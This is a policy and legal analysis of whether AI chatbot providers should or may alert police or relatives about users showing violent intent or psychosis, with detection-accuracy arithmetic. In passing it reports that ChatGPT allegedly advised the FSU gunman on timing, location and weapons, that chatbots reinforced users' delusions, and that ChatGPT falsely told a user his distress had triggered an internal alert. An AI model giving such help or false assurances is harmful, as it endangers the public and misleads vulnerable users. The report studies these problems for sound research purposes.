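On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed six people at the local secondary school, five of them children, before killing herself. OpenAI has acknowledged that it banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, and that she opened a second one. It said it had not reported her because her messages didn't show an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others, as its rules then required. OpenAI has since loosened that threshold and said it would have reported the account under the new rules.

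Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claims that OpenAI's software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that its safety team recommended telling the police, and that senior managers overruled the team to protect the company's reputation. The plaintiffs say the decision lay with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

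Seven families and victims sued OpenAI in April 2026, and dozens more suits followed in September. British Columbia joined them on 21 September and told a federal court in California that OpenAI's leaders had rejected a recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

So far, OpenAI has mostly argued about where to hold the trials. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes the company's argument that the shooting raises questions about British Columbia's police, mental health treatment, gun rules and schools, which the province's courts are best placed to judge. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports OpenAI's further argument that a Californian court could not compel many of the witnesses to testify. These motions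 leave open whether the company should have warned anyone.

The choice of country could matter a good deal. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), which also began in British Columbia, Canada's Supreme Court allowed a psychiatrist to reveal what an accused man had told him, because the man posed a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable group of people. The ruling did not establish a duty to warn. The families might therefore have less precedent to rely on in Canada than in California, where they could at least start from *Tarasoff*.

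The suits are about telling the police. Neither OpenAI nor the authorities have published the conversations, so it isn't known whether the user named a victim or showed any sign of delusion in them. But the first person to die was the user's mother, who lived with her. Calling the mother in June 2025 might have helped, or it might have alarmed a dangerous teenager months earlier. If the messages did describe an attack, the reason to warn the mother would have been that she lived with someone planning to shoot people, whether or not her daughter was delusional.

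### Florida State University

OpenAI has addressed the duty to warn more directly in a suit over the shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. Vandana Joshi's husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of the two people who died. PBS reports that she sued after state authorities disclosed that ChatGPT had told the gunman which times and places on campus would allow the most victims, and which gun and ammunition to use. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a second suit in August 2026 (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

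OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss Joshi's suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument concerns whether OpenAI could have known of the danger, and the second concerns its relationship with the user. The first would be harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge cases if OpenAI staff did recommend a report, so the company could win in Florida and still lose those cases.

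OpenAI also relies on the First Amendment. Joshi replied that it can't shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In May 2025 another federal judge in Florida let most of a suit against Character.AI over a 14-year-old's suicide go ahead, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The defence fits complaints about what ChatGPT told the gunman better than it fits a complaint that OpenAI's staff failed to call anyone.

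Police said the gunman used a handgun belonging to his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy. If someone had told her he was asking about guns and crowds, she could have locked it away. *Tarasoff* might allow such a call as one of the "other steps" that could protect a victim. But a company would first need a duty to protect the people on campus, and nobody has suggested that it would owe her a call merely because her stepson seemed unwell.

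As of early December 2026, no court in these cases appears to have decided whether an AI provider has a duty to warn. The order in the Jane Doe suit was only a temporary measure to protect her.

### Laws that require a provider to contact someone

A legislature could create a duty to alert relatives without waiting for the courts. China has come closest, with draft rules its internet regulator published in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personalities and offer emotional interaction. If a user explicitly talked of suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation and the provider would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers would collect these contact details from children and elderly people when they signed up. For elderly users, providers would also have to alert the emergency contact if the user's life, health or property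 was at risk.

The government issued the final rules in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They appear to keep the draft's basic design, in which the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact when a user is in extreme danger, such as when the user states a clear intention to attempt suicide. The draft also told providers to intervene when users showed extreme emotions or signs of addiction. Someone in a manic episode could fit that description, but the provider could intervene by offering reassurance and advice to seek help. Neither version makes a delusion alone a reason to contact anyone. A healthy man of 36 has no guardian and may never have given the provider an emergency contact, so the provider could have no one to contact about someone like Gavalas.

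Some American states require operators of AI companions to refer users to crisis services. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to look for suicidal thoughts and self-harm and point the user to a crisis service. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar protocol. It also makes operators report each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals they have made, and lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Washington State and Oregon passed similar laws in 2026 that take effect in January 2027. These laws concern suicide and self-harm, and none of them requires operators to alert an adult's relatives about psychosis. A bill in Congress, the CHAT Act, would require companies to tell parents when a child mentions suicide to a companion chatbot, but this requirement doesn't cover adults or delusions.

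In Canada, the debate since Tumbler Ridge has been about when companies should report dangerous users to the authorities. None of the proposals, including Bill C-34, seems to require a company to tell a family that a harmless user is psychotic.

### When a company promises an alert

A provider could also take on a duty by offering to alert people. American courts generally hold that someone who undertakes to protect another person must use reasonable care if the other person relies on the promise or if carelessness makes the danger worse. Suppose a woman names her brother as her trusted contact and tells him he doesn't need to keep checking on her because ChatGPT will let him know if she is suicidal. If OpenAI's reviewers saw that she had a clear suicide plan but forgot to send the alert, her family could argue that she would have been safer if the company had never offered the feature.

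OpenAI could fairly answer that it tells contacts the system may misread how a user feels, and that it hasn't promised to catch every crisis. The promise also covers only self-harm, so her brother could not expect an alert about her belief that the chatbot was divine. If OpenAI extended the feature to delusions, it would take on some legal risk that it could avoid by offering nothing. A legislature that wanted such alerts could limit the company's liability for honest mistakes while holding it responsible for ignoring its promise to send them.

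## What may a provider lawfully tell a relative?

A provider may want to alert a relative even when it has no duty to, but privacy law limits what it can disclose. In the United States, a psychiatrist often has clearer permission to talk to a patient's mother than OpenAI has to talk to a user's mother.

### What a clinician may tell the family

American clinicians follow the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces. According to HHS's *HIPAA Privacy Rule and Sharing Information Related to Mental Health*, a clinician may talk to relatives or friends involved in an adult's care if the patient agrees or doesn't object when given the chance. The clinician may also infer that the patient doesn't object, for example because she has brought her sister to the appointment. Even then,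 the clinician may share only what is relevant to the sister's part in the patient's care.

If a patient who can make her own decisions objects to sharing information with relatives, the clinician must normally respect that. In HHS's example, a nurse may not discuss a patient's mental health with the patient's brother once the patient has said she doesn't want her family to know.

The rule differs for patients who can't agree or object, which HHS says may be because of temporary psychosis. Under 45 CFR 164.510(b), the clinician then decides whether telling a relative is in the patient's best interests, considering any wishes the patient expressed earlier. Once the patient recovers, the clinician should ask them about any future disclosures. If Jacob Irwin had objected to his mother hearing about his condition, his doctors could still have told her if they judged him too ill to decide. That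 judgment would have been awkward, though not impossible, to make while they were letting him sign himself out.

Even if a competent patient refuses, 45 CFR 164.512(j) lets a clinician alert someone who is reasonably able to help if the clinician believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent or lessen a "serious and imminent threat" to the patient or others. The regulation presumes good faith if the clinician relied on actual knowledge or on a credible account from someone who appeared to know. HHS has also promised not to second-guess a clinician's good-faith belief about such a threat. All these rules permit disclosure without requiring it, and stricter state laws may still forbid it.

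HIPAA also lets clinicians listen to relatives. If a mother tells her son's psychiatrist something in confidence and the son later asks for his records, the psychiatrist may withhold anything she said that would probably identify her.

### Why HIPAA rarely applies to a chatbot

HIPAA applies to health insurers, most health care providers and the companies that handle patients' data for them. It doesn't apply to OpenAI when someone uses the ordinary version of ChatGPT, even if the conversation is about psychosis. If a hospital hired OpenAI to run a chatbot for its patients, HIPAA would normally apply.

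HIPAA's restrictions and permissions don't apply to a provider the law doesn't cover, such as OpenAI. A psychiatrist who thinks a patient is too psychotic to make decisions can rely on a specific HIPAA rule to call his mother. OpenAI has no such rule to rely on, and an older law about email may forbid it from making a similar call.

### The Stored Communications Act

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to protect messages that people leave with communications companies. A covered company may not knowingly disclose the contents of a user's communications to anyone unless an exception applies. Users can sue over a deliberate violation for at least $1,000.

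The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, lists nine exceptions, none of them for relatives. One permits disclosure with the sender's "lawful consent." Another lets a company disclose contents to a "governmental entity" if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. According to GovInfo, the federal government's document service, the Act defines a governmental entity as a department or agency of the federal government, a state or a state's political subdivision.

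If the Act covers Google, the company could have told the police what Jonathan Gavalas had written when he drove to the Miami airport area with knives, but it could not have told his father. Under HIPAA, a psychiatrist in the same position could have called either. The Act's exception also covers other public agencies, such as a county mental health team, so where one exists a provider could alert clinicians instead of armed officers. The clinicians could then call the family, subject to their own privacy rules, because the Act restricts only the provider.

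Congress could add an exception for relatives, perhaps limited to emergencies. Brookings' *It’s time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) describes six proposals for updating the Act and related laws. They mostly concern government access to data, and none would let a company alert a family.

### Whether the Act covers chatbots

The Act covers electronic communication services, which let users send or receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) argues that chatbot companies may well be both, but found no reported decision on whether the Act protects a one-to-one conversation with a chatbot.

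Riana Pfefferkorn, a specialist in surveillance law, has no doubt that the Act covers chatbots. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026), she points out that courts have treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though a computer answers. A federal agent also cited the Act when seeking a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the citation from a template. Lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that the Act probably covers many chatbots, but warned that its outdated definitions could lead a court to decide otherwise.

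One reason for doubt is that users send messages to ChatGPT itself rather than using it to reach other people. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that the airline JetBlue was not a communications provider merely because customers exchanged information with it on its website. Pfefferkorn's website cases show that such exchanges are communications, but not whether the company receiving them is a provider under the Act. OpenAI fits the second category better, since it processes and stores what users send.

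A chatbot company might also claim to be the "intended recipient" of its users' messages. The Act accepts consent from either the sender or the recipient, so the company could argue that its own consent is enough. Courts have good reason to resist that reading because it would leave users with almost no protection.

In *Snap v. Superior Court* (2024), a murder defendant sought messages held by Snap and Meta. The California Court of Appeal held that the Stored Communications Act didn't cover the two companies because they could access and use customers' information for their own business purposes. OpenAI uses many consumers' conversations to improve its models, so by the same reasoning the Act probably wouldn't cover it either. Oddly, a company that used its customers' conversations for its own purposes could then tell their families more than a company that only stored them.

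The digital-rights group EFF has urged California's Supreme Court to overrule the decision. A Lawfare article on the Act's history argues that Congress deliberately chose broad definitions of the providers and data covered, so that the law would outlast the technology of 1986. That history supports applying the Act to chatbots, but a company planning alerts can't yet be sure whether it applies.

Jones Day (2026) reports that a federal court refused to treat a defendant's conversations with Claude as confidential, on the ground that users of public AI platforms lack "substantial privacy interests" in them. The court was deciding whether attorney-client privilege protected the conversations, so its ruling doesn't settle whether Anthropic could lawfully send them to the defendant's relatives.

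### Whether a vague alert discloses "contents"

OpenAI's alerts to trusted contacts don't quote the user's conversations, but the Act may still apply to them. Federal law defines contents as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, so a summary can disclose contents just as a transcript can.

Suppose OpenAI had written to Irwin's mother in May 2025 without his consent. "Your son thinks he has made faster-than-light travel possible" would plainly have disclosed the contents of his messages. "Your son may be losing touch with reality" probably would have too, since it conveys OpenAI's conclusion about what the messages meant. OpenAI could argue that this sentence describes Irwin rather than his messages, but it would have learned about him only from the messages. "Please check on your son" doesn't mention the messages, though his mother would realise that something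 in them had prompted it.

OpenAI would have taken less legal risk by writing, "Your son has sent 1,460 messages in two days." In a 2014 case about the games company Zynga, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states distinguished a message's intended meaning from records of its characteristics. The Act lets a provider give such records to anyone except the government. But no court seems to have decided whether any of these alerts would disclose the contents of a message. A mother might find the number useful, because it would suggest that her son was barely sleeping.

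### State health data laws and companies' promises

Some states have passed laws for health information that HIPAA doesn't cover. Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, covers mental health information that a company infers with software. A company generally needs opt-in consent to share such data, separate from the consent to collect it. Accepting the company's general terms of use doesn't count as consent. Consumers can withdraw their consent and can sue companies that violate the act.

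The Washington law has no express exception for a medical emergency. It restricts sharing with third parties, which it defines as "entities", so a company might argue that a user's mother isn't an entity. That argument would be a risky basis for an alert programme. Nevada has a similar law, though consumers there can't sue under it.

California's medical confidentiality law treats some mental health apps as health care providers. The rule applies to services that market themselves as facilitating mental health care, so it probably doesn't cover ChatGPT in general use, but it could cover a chatbot sold as a therapist.

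A company must also keep its privacy promises, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023 the FTC required the online counselling service BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for sharing customers' health information with Facebook and other companies for advertising after promising to keep it private. A company that alerts a worried father has a much better motive, but it could still be deceiving the user if it had promised never to send such an alert.

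Providers' policies can be hard to interpret. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) examined 27 public documents from six large American AI companies. The paper is about reports to the police, which it distinguishes from alerts to guardians or chosen contacts. No company explained whether its broad data-sharing terms or its narrower safety notices took precedence. A user who had read a narrow notice could reasonably feel misled if the company relied on the broad terms to contact her brother.

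A company could avoid this by describing family alerts clearly before it introduces them. Adding them quietly to an existing policy would be risky, because the FTC has warned AI companies that changing their terms this way may itself be unfair or deceptive. Clear notice would reduce the risk of deception, but the company would still need the consent that Washington requires.

### European data protection law

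The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to American companies that offer chatbots to people in the EU. It gives special protection to data about a person's health, including mental health. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection doesn't depend on whether the information is correct. In 2024 the court held that orders for pharmacy medicines were health data even if the medicines were only probably for the customer. A label such as "possible psychosis" is therefore likely to be health data even when the software is wrong.

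This affects detection as well as alerts. If OpenAI attaches that label to an account, it is processing health data even before it contacts anybody. In 2017, Facebook announced a worldwide rollout of software to detect suicidal posts but left out the EU, which many commentators attributed to European privacy law.

To process health data, a company needs an ordinary legal basis and must also meet one of a short list of special conditions. For a trusted contact, the most suitable is the user's explicit consent. The user must know what they are agreeing to, so consent to alerts about suicide wouldn't cover alerts about delusions. Under Article 7, people can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. This is a serious obstacle to letting users choose a waiting period before they can remove a contact.

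Without consent, a company might rely on the user's "vital interests", which roughly means the protection of life. Article 6 allows this for ordinary personal data whether or not the person could consent, but Article 9 allows it for health data only if the person is "physically or legally incapable of giving consent". An unconscious man plainly meets that test. It is less clear that the Danish student did, because he could read and answer a question from ChatGPT, and nothing suggests that a court had limited his legal capacity. A lawyer could argue that severe psychosis makes valid consent impossible, but the test is much harder to meet than HIPAA's, which lets a clinician make that judgement about a temporary psychosis. The UK's data protection regulator says that a company can't use this ground to override the refusal of someone who is able to consent.

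EU countries can create further exceptions for important public interests. The UK, which kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has a safeguarding exception that can allow a company to use health data without consent to protect an adult who needs care and support, is at risk of harm and can't protect himself because of those needs. The company must also show a substantial public interest and a good reason for not getting consent. A British provider might be able to use this exception for someone like Gavalas, but it would be hard to justify for someone who merely held a strange belief.

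European law also complicates reports from relatives. If a mother writes to OpenAI about her son, the GDPR generally requires the company to tell him within a month that it has the information and who provided it. Exceptions include cases where telling him would seriously impair the purpose of using the information, and the company must take her rights into account if he asks for a copy of his data. But OpenAI couldn't promise every European relative the confidentiality that a psychiatrist can offer under HIPAA.

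### The woman who believes ChatGPT loves her

Suppose the woman who is certain that ChatGPT loves her, but is in no immediate danger, lives in Seattle. While she was well, she named her brother as a contact and agreed separately to alerts about suicide and about losing touch with reality. Her consent would satisfy the Stored Communications Act, and would probably satisfy Washington's law too if OpenAI had worded its request clearly. OpenAI could send her brother the message she had approved, but not her conversations.

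If she lived in Copenhagen, her explicit consent could cover both the detection and the alert. But if she began to distrust her brother and removed him, OpenAI would almost certainly have to stop at once, even if she had asked it in advance to wait three days. The Stored Communications Act has no rule on whether a person can bind herself in this way, but Washington's right to withdraw consent would make it risky to ignore her there too.

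Suppose she never named anyone. In Seattle, the emergency exception wouldn't apply, because nobody is in danger and her brother isn't a government agency. OpenAI might tell him only how many messages she sends, which the federal Act may allow. But if it wrote to him because its software had inferred a delusion, the alert could still reveal health data without the consent Washington requires. In a state with no such law, if a court followed *Snap*, the main limit might be what the company had promised its users. A company that had openly reserved the right to alert relatives might then be able to do so.

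In Copenhagen, OpenAI would not have her consent and could not rely on her vital interests, since her life isn't at risk and she can be asked for consent. In either city, it could ask whether she wants her brother to know. If she refused, ChatGPT could still encourage her to talk to him herself. If he wrote to OpenAI first, the company could read his message, but in Copenhagen it might have to tell her who sent it.

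## How well can deterioration be detected, and what threshold would justify an alert?

The woman in Seattle who agreed to an alert if she lost touch with reality would still depend on software to detect it. No AI provider appears to have published figures on how accurately it detects psychosis in its users. But researchers have measured parts of the task, and simple arithmetic shows how accurate a detector would have to be for most of its alerts to be correct.

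### What a system could look for

The most useful sign is probably a change from the user's own habits. A student who used to ask about citations on weekday afternoons and now sends 700 messages a day until dawn shows such a change, while someone who has always written at 3 a.m. may just work nights. After a few weeks of ordinary use, a system could learn how much each person writes, at what hours and on how many topics, and then watch for changes.

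Barnett and colleagues (2018) looked for signs of relapse in phone data from 17 people with schizophrenia. Unusual behaviour was 71% more common in the two weeks before a relapse than at other times, but it was also fairly common when no relapse followed.

The user's messages offer other signs. He may become more certain, moving from "could this be a pattern?" to "this proves it". He may start to believe that unrelated things, such as adverts or number plates, are about him. He may write that his sister doesn't understand and that he has stopped answering her calls. Combinations are more revealing than single signs. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) describes OpenAI's plan to notice when a user feels invincible after going without sleep. Plenty of healthy people feel invincible or go without sleep, but the two together suggest mania.

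Distress matters as well, since psychiatric inpatients differed from Hare Krishnas and Druids more in their distress and preoccupation than in their beliefs. *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (2026) uses a language model to label the belief, the emotion and the behaviour separately. In one of its examples, a speaker is sure that others are monitoring his email and feels afraid all the time. The model should record a persecutory delusion and, separately, moderate fear.

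*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking. Nine contained pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, nine discussed whether the AI was sentient, and three users felt watched. Yet when a language model labelled all 391,562 messages, it found delusional thinking in only 15.5% of those written by users. Even in these extreme cases, a system that checked one message at a time would have found nothing delusional in most of what the users wrote.

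A detector therefore has to combine evidence over days or weeks. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries", which could help with this. They are short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can consult in later conversations. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. They cover only self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited, unspecified time, so a delusion that grows over two months might outlast them.

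### What the messages leave out

A gap of eight hours between messages may mean that the user slept, or that he switched to another chatbot. Unless he mentions it, the provider can't tell whether he has stopped eating, taken drugs or missed work, or whether his family is already trying to get him to a doctor. If he suspects that someone is monitoring him, he may hide his beliefs, as the Danish student did when he wanted to leave hospital.

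Fiction is hard to separate from illness because the words can be identical. A novelist whose narrator decodes secret messages in adverts may type the same sentences as a man who believes he has received them. In role-play, a user can also begin by pretending and end by believing, without any change in what he writes. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to help the labelling software tell role-play from sincere statements, and it still made mistakes.

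Religious language is similarly hard to interpret. A woman who writes that God told her to leave her job may be describing a kind of prayer that everyone in her church practises.

Some people really are being persecuted. Suppose a woman's former husband has hidden a tracker in her car. She might write that he always knows where she is, that nobody believes her and that she is afraid to sleep. A textbook description of paranoia could include all three statements.

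*The Dynamics of Delusion*, a 2026 study of how users and chatbots reinforce each other's false beliefs, handles some of these cases through its definition of delusion. Its software counts a message only if the writer seems to believe something impossible or highly implausible, and it excludes jokes, stories and hypotheticals. It would not flag the woman with the tracker, because stalking is plausible. But it would miss a man who is falsely and unshakeably certain that his wife is having an affair.

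### How accurate detectors are

A detector's positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of its flags that are correct. Its recall is the share of true cases that it catches. For users' messages, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) reports a positive predictive value of 67% and a recall of 80%. The researchers compared the software with the majority view of three human raters, who agreed only moderately (0.53 on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the software's apparent errors may therefore be cases on which reasonable people disagree.

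*AI Psychosis* (2026) reports better results: a positive predictive value of 94% and a recall of 88%. Its classifier was trained on Reddit posts, half of them from forums where people discuss delusion-related experiences. When two people read a sample of 100 posts, their judgement matched the forum label for only 80, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the forum. The published scores imply that the classifier wrongly flagged between 2% and 6% of ordinary posts. That error rate is tolerable in a test where delusions are common, but not when a company is scanning millions of healthy people.

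Some of the most impressive results come from recorded interviews. Bedi and colleagues (2015) analysed the speech of 34 young people at high risk of psychosis and correctly identified all five who later developed it. Corcoran and colleagues (2018) tested a similar method across two groups and found an accuracy of about 80%. Both methods relied heavily on how well one phrase followed from the last. They would probably work poorly on the chatbot cases, because most of those users write fluently.

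In the closest study of relapse, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) collected 52,815 Facebook posts from 51 young people who had recently developed psychosis. In the month before they were hospitalized for a relapse, participants used more words about anger and death and fewer about friends and work. The software correctly cleared 71% of the periods when participants were well and wrongly flagged the other 29%. A clinic might accept that rate for 51 patients it already knows, but among a million healthy users it would produce about 290,000 false alarms.

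Detecting suicidal thoughts seems easier, probably because people state them more directly. In the 19 logs, two of the researchers checked every message that the software had flagged as suicidal or violent, and upheld 69 of 81 suicide flags (85%) but only 82 of 133 violence flags (62%). OpenAI thus had some reason to begin its contact alerts with self-harm, though systems still miss some of these cases. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's existing alerts for teenagers had not worked as intended.

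### Tests of replies are not tests of detection

Much of the published research measures how a chatbot responds to a deluded user, not how well it can distinguish that user from others. Sterna and colleagues, for example, used a single script about a man who was becoming psychotic. A model that treated every user as ill would have recognised him, so the results don't give a false-alarm rate. Moore and colleagues' *DelusionEval* can't give one either, because all its conversations come from people who had been harmed.

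Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft think companies should monitor the chatbot instead of the user. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, they argue that harm depends too much on a user's circumstances to measure from chat records. Their software looks for eight risky behaviours in the chatbot's replies, such as claiming to be conscious or presenting itself as better than human company. On replies that a person had labelled, its best version had a positive predictive value of 86% and a recall of 76%. These are good figures, but they don't measure whether any user is ill. A user who is well may receive dozens of such replies while enjoying a romantic story.

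Still, this kind of monitoring could help a lot without a diagnosis. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler analysed more than a million words of Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged what ChatGPT had written to Brooks. OpenAI could have acted on these flags by correcting ChatGPT, without deciding whether Brooks was psychotic or telling anyone about him. ChatGPT also assured Brooks that his distress had automatically triggered an internal alert. Adler describes this as a false promise, and it could have led Brooks to think that help was coming.

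### How many users show signs

Before OpenAI recognised the problem, its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation but didn't search conversations for psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The company published its first estimate in October 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that around 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

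OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new estimate of how many show signs of psychosis. No new estimate seems to have appeared by December 2026. If the earlier rate still holds, about 630,000 people show possible signs each week.

OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of users identified by software that sometimes flags healthy people and misses ill ones. If it wrongly flagged 0.03% of healthy users, false alarms would make up more than two-fifths of all flagged users. Missed cases, by contrast, would lower the estimate. OpenAI warns that the estimate may change materially as its methods improve, and that a useful detector of rare emergencies has to tolerate some false positives.

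### Why most alerts could be wrong

If OpenAI's figure is exactly right, 700 out of a million users are losing touch with reality. A detector that catches 90% of them will correctly flag 630 and miss 70. The number of false alarms depends on how often it wrongly flags the other 999,300.

| Healthy users wrongly flagged | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
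| 1% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 630 | 999 | 39% |
| 0.01% | 630 | 100 | 86% |

If a detector correctly clears 99% of healthy people, 94 of every 100 relatives it alerts would still receive a false alarm. Detecting all 700 true cases would raise the share of correct alerts only from 5.9% to 6.5%. For most alerts to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag well under one in a thousand healthy people, and no published detector has been shown to do this.

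These figures are for a single check. If the company checked everyone weekly and wrongly flagged a random 0.1% of healthy users each time, about 5% of them would get at least one false flag within a year. In practice, the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly, such as horror writers and members of small religious groups. Fewer people would then be affected, but their relatives might be wrongly told every month that they were losing touch with reality.

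Many of the 700 would also have an illness that is already known. Jongsma and colleagues (2019) pooled international studies and estimated about 27 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year, or roughly five a week among a million users. The median time without treatment was 16 weeks in the comparison areas for the Norwegian early-detection scheme. If each new case went untreated for that long, about 80 of the million users would be in an untreated first episode at any time. An alert could help these people most, because nobody may have noticed their illness, but they are even rarer than assumed in the table.

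### What human reviewers can add

A human reviewer can read the surrounding conversation and see, for example, that the secret messages are part of a thriller. Suppose trained reviewers check every flag from the detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy users, and they confirm 90% of the true cases and dismiss 80% of the false ones. That would leave 567 correct alerts and 200 false ones. About 74% of the alerts would then be right, up from 39%, but the system would miss 133 of the 700 cases instead of 70.

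Reviewers may catch fewer of the software's mistakes than this example assumes, because they read the same text and some of the same things will mislead them. They can't hear the user's voice, ask him a question or find out whether his neighbour really is following him. Experts also disagree with each other. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rate how concerning a chatbot's behaviour was in simulated conversations. Two clinicians rating the same exchange agreed only modestly, with a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.49 between a clinician and the automated judge. Judging from a stranger's messages whether he is psychotic is probably no easier than judging a chatbot's behaviour.

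Reviewers may also lack the time to read a user's full history. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, Brooks's conversations would take about 67 hours to read, while OpenAI aims to review a self-harm alert in under an hour. Reviewers would have to rely on extracts or automated summaries, which may leave out the context showing that a worrying message was a joke or part of a writing exercise.

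Reviewing the flags would also require a large staff. With 900 million users, the middle detector in the table would produce almost 1.5 million flags a week, which at ten minutes each is full-time work for about 6,000 people. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that already could not keep up with disturbing messages. The task becomes manageable if the company reviews only flags for users who have named a contact and agreed to this kind of alert. If 1% of users had done so, about 60 reviewers would be enough.

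Information from outside the chat can help more than rereading the chat. Suppose the software flags a man, and the flag has a 6% chance of being right. Then his mother writes that he has quit his job and hardly sleeps. If relatives of people who are ill are 20 times as likely to send such a report as relatives of people wrongly flagged, the chance that he is ill rises to about 56%. The factor of 20 is only an illustration, but the example shows how letting families send reports could make a mediocre detector useful.

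### When an alert does more good than harm

How sure a company should be depends on what a correct alert achieves and what a false one costs. Let *p* be the probability that the user really is losing touch with reality. Let *B* be the net benefit of a correct alert, after subtracting the privacy it costs and anything that would have happened without it. Let *C* be the harm of a false alert. If the company sends the alert, the expected gain is

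*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is more than zero when *p*(*B* + *C*) is greater than *C*. So, provided that *B* is positive, the company should send an alert only if

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

These invented values show how the rule would apply to someone like Jacob Irwin, who stopped sleeping and sent hundreds of messages about his discovery. A false alert does 1 unit of harm. A correct alert has a 10% chance of preventing a long hospital stay, which would do 100 units of harm, but it also exposes his beliefs to his mother, which does 2. *B* is therefore 10 − 2, or 8, and the company should alert her if the probability that the alert is correct is above 1/9, or about 11%. In the table, the detector that wrongly flags 1% of healthy users is below this threshold, while the one that wrongly flags 0.1% is well above it.

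The woman who believes that ChatGPT loves her still sleeps and works as usual. If an alert had only a 1% chance of preventing the same harm, *B* would be 1 − 2, or −1, and telling her brother would be wrong even if the company were certain that she was deluded.

*B* is also negative if the contact is unsafe. The woman with a tracker in her car may have named her husband before they separated, and a message that she seems confused could help him discredit or find her. No probability of deterioration justifies that alert, but a company that put a negative *B* into the formula could get the opposite answer. If *B* were −2 and *C* were 1, the threshold would be −1, and every user would appear to exceed it. The company must check that alerting this contact would help before it considers how likely deterioration is.

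Nobody has measured *B* or *C* for chatbot alerts, so any threshold chosen today is partly a guess. *C* should also include users who stop confiding in a chatbot because they have heard about false alarms. But most of the harm of a false alert falls on the user, who can judge, while well, how bad it would be. One person might want her brother told at the first hint of mania, while another might want a relative told only when reviewers are nearly certain. A company could ask each user to choose a threshold, but it would first have to tell them how often its alerts are wrong.

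### OpenAI's thresholds and clinical standards

OpenAI alerts a trusted contact when reviewers decide that a conversation about self-harm "may indicate a serious safety concern". The word "may" makes this a fairly low bar. OpenAI sets a higher bar for calling the police, whom it notifies of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" after a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Canada's AI minister that a recent change to these criteria allowed staff to refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack (O'Leary, 2026).

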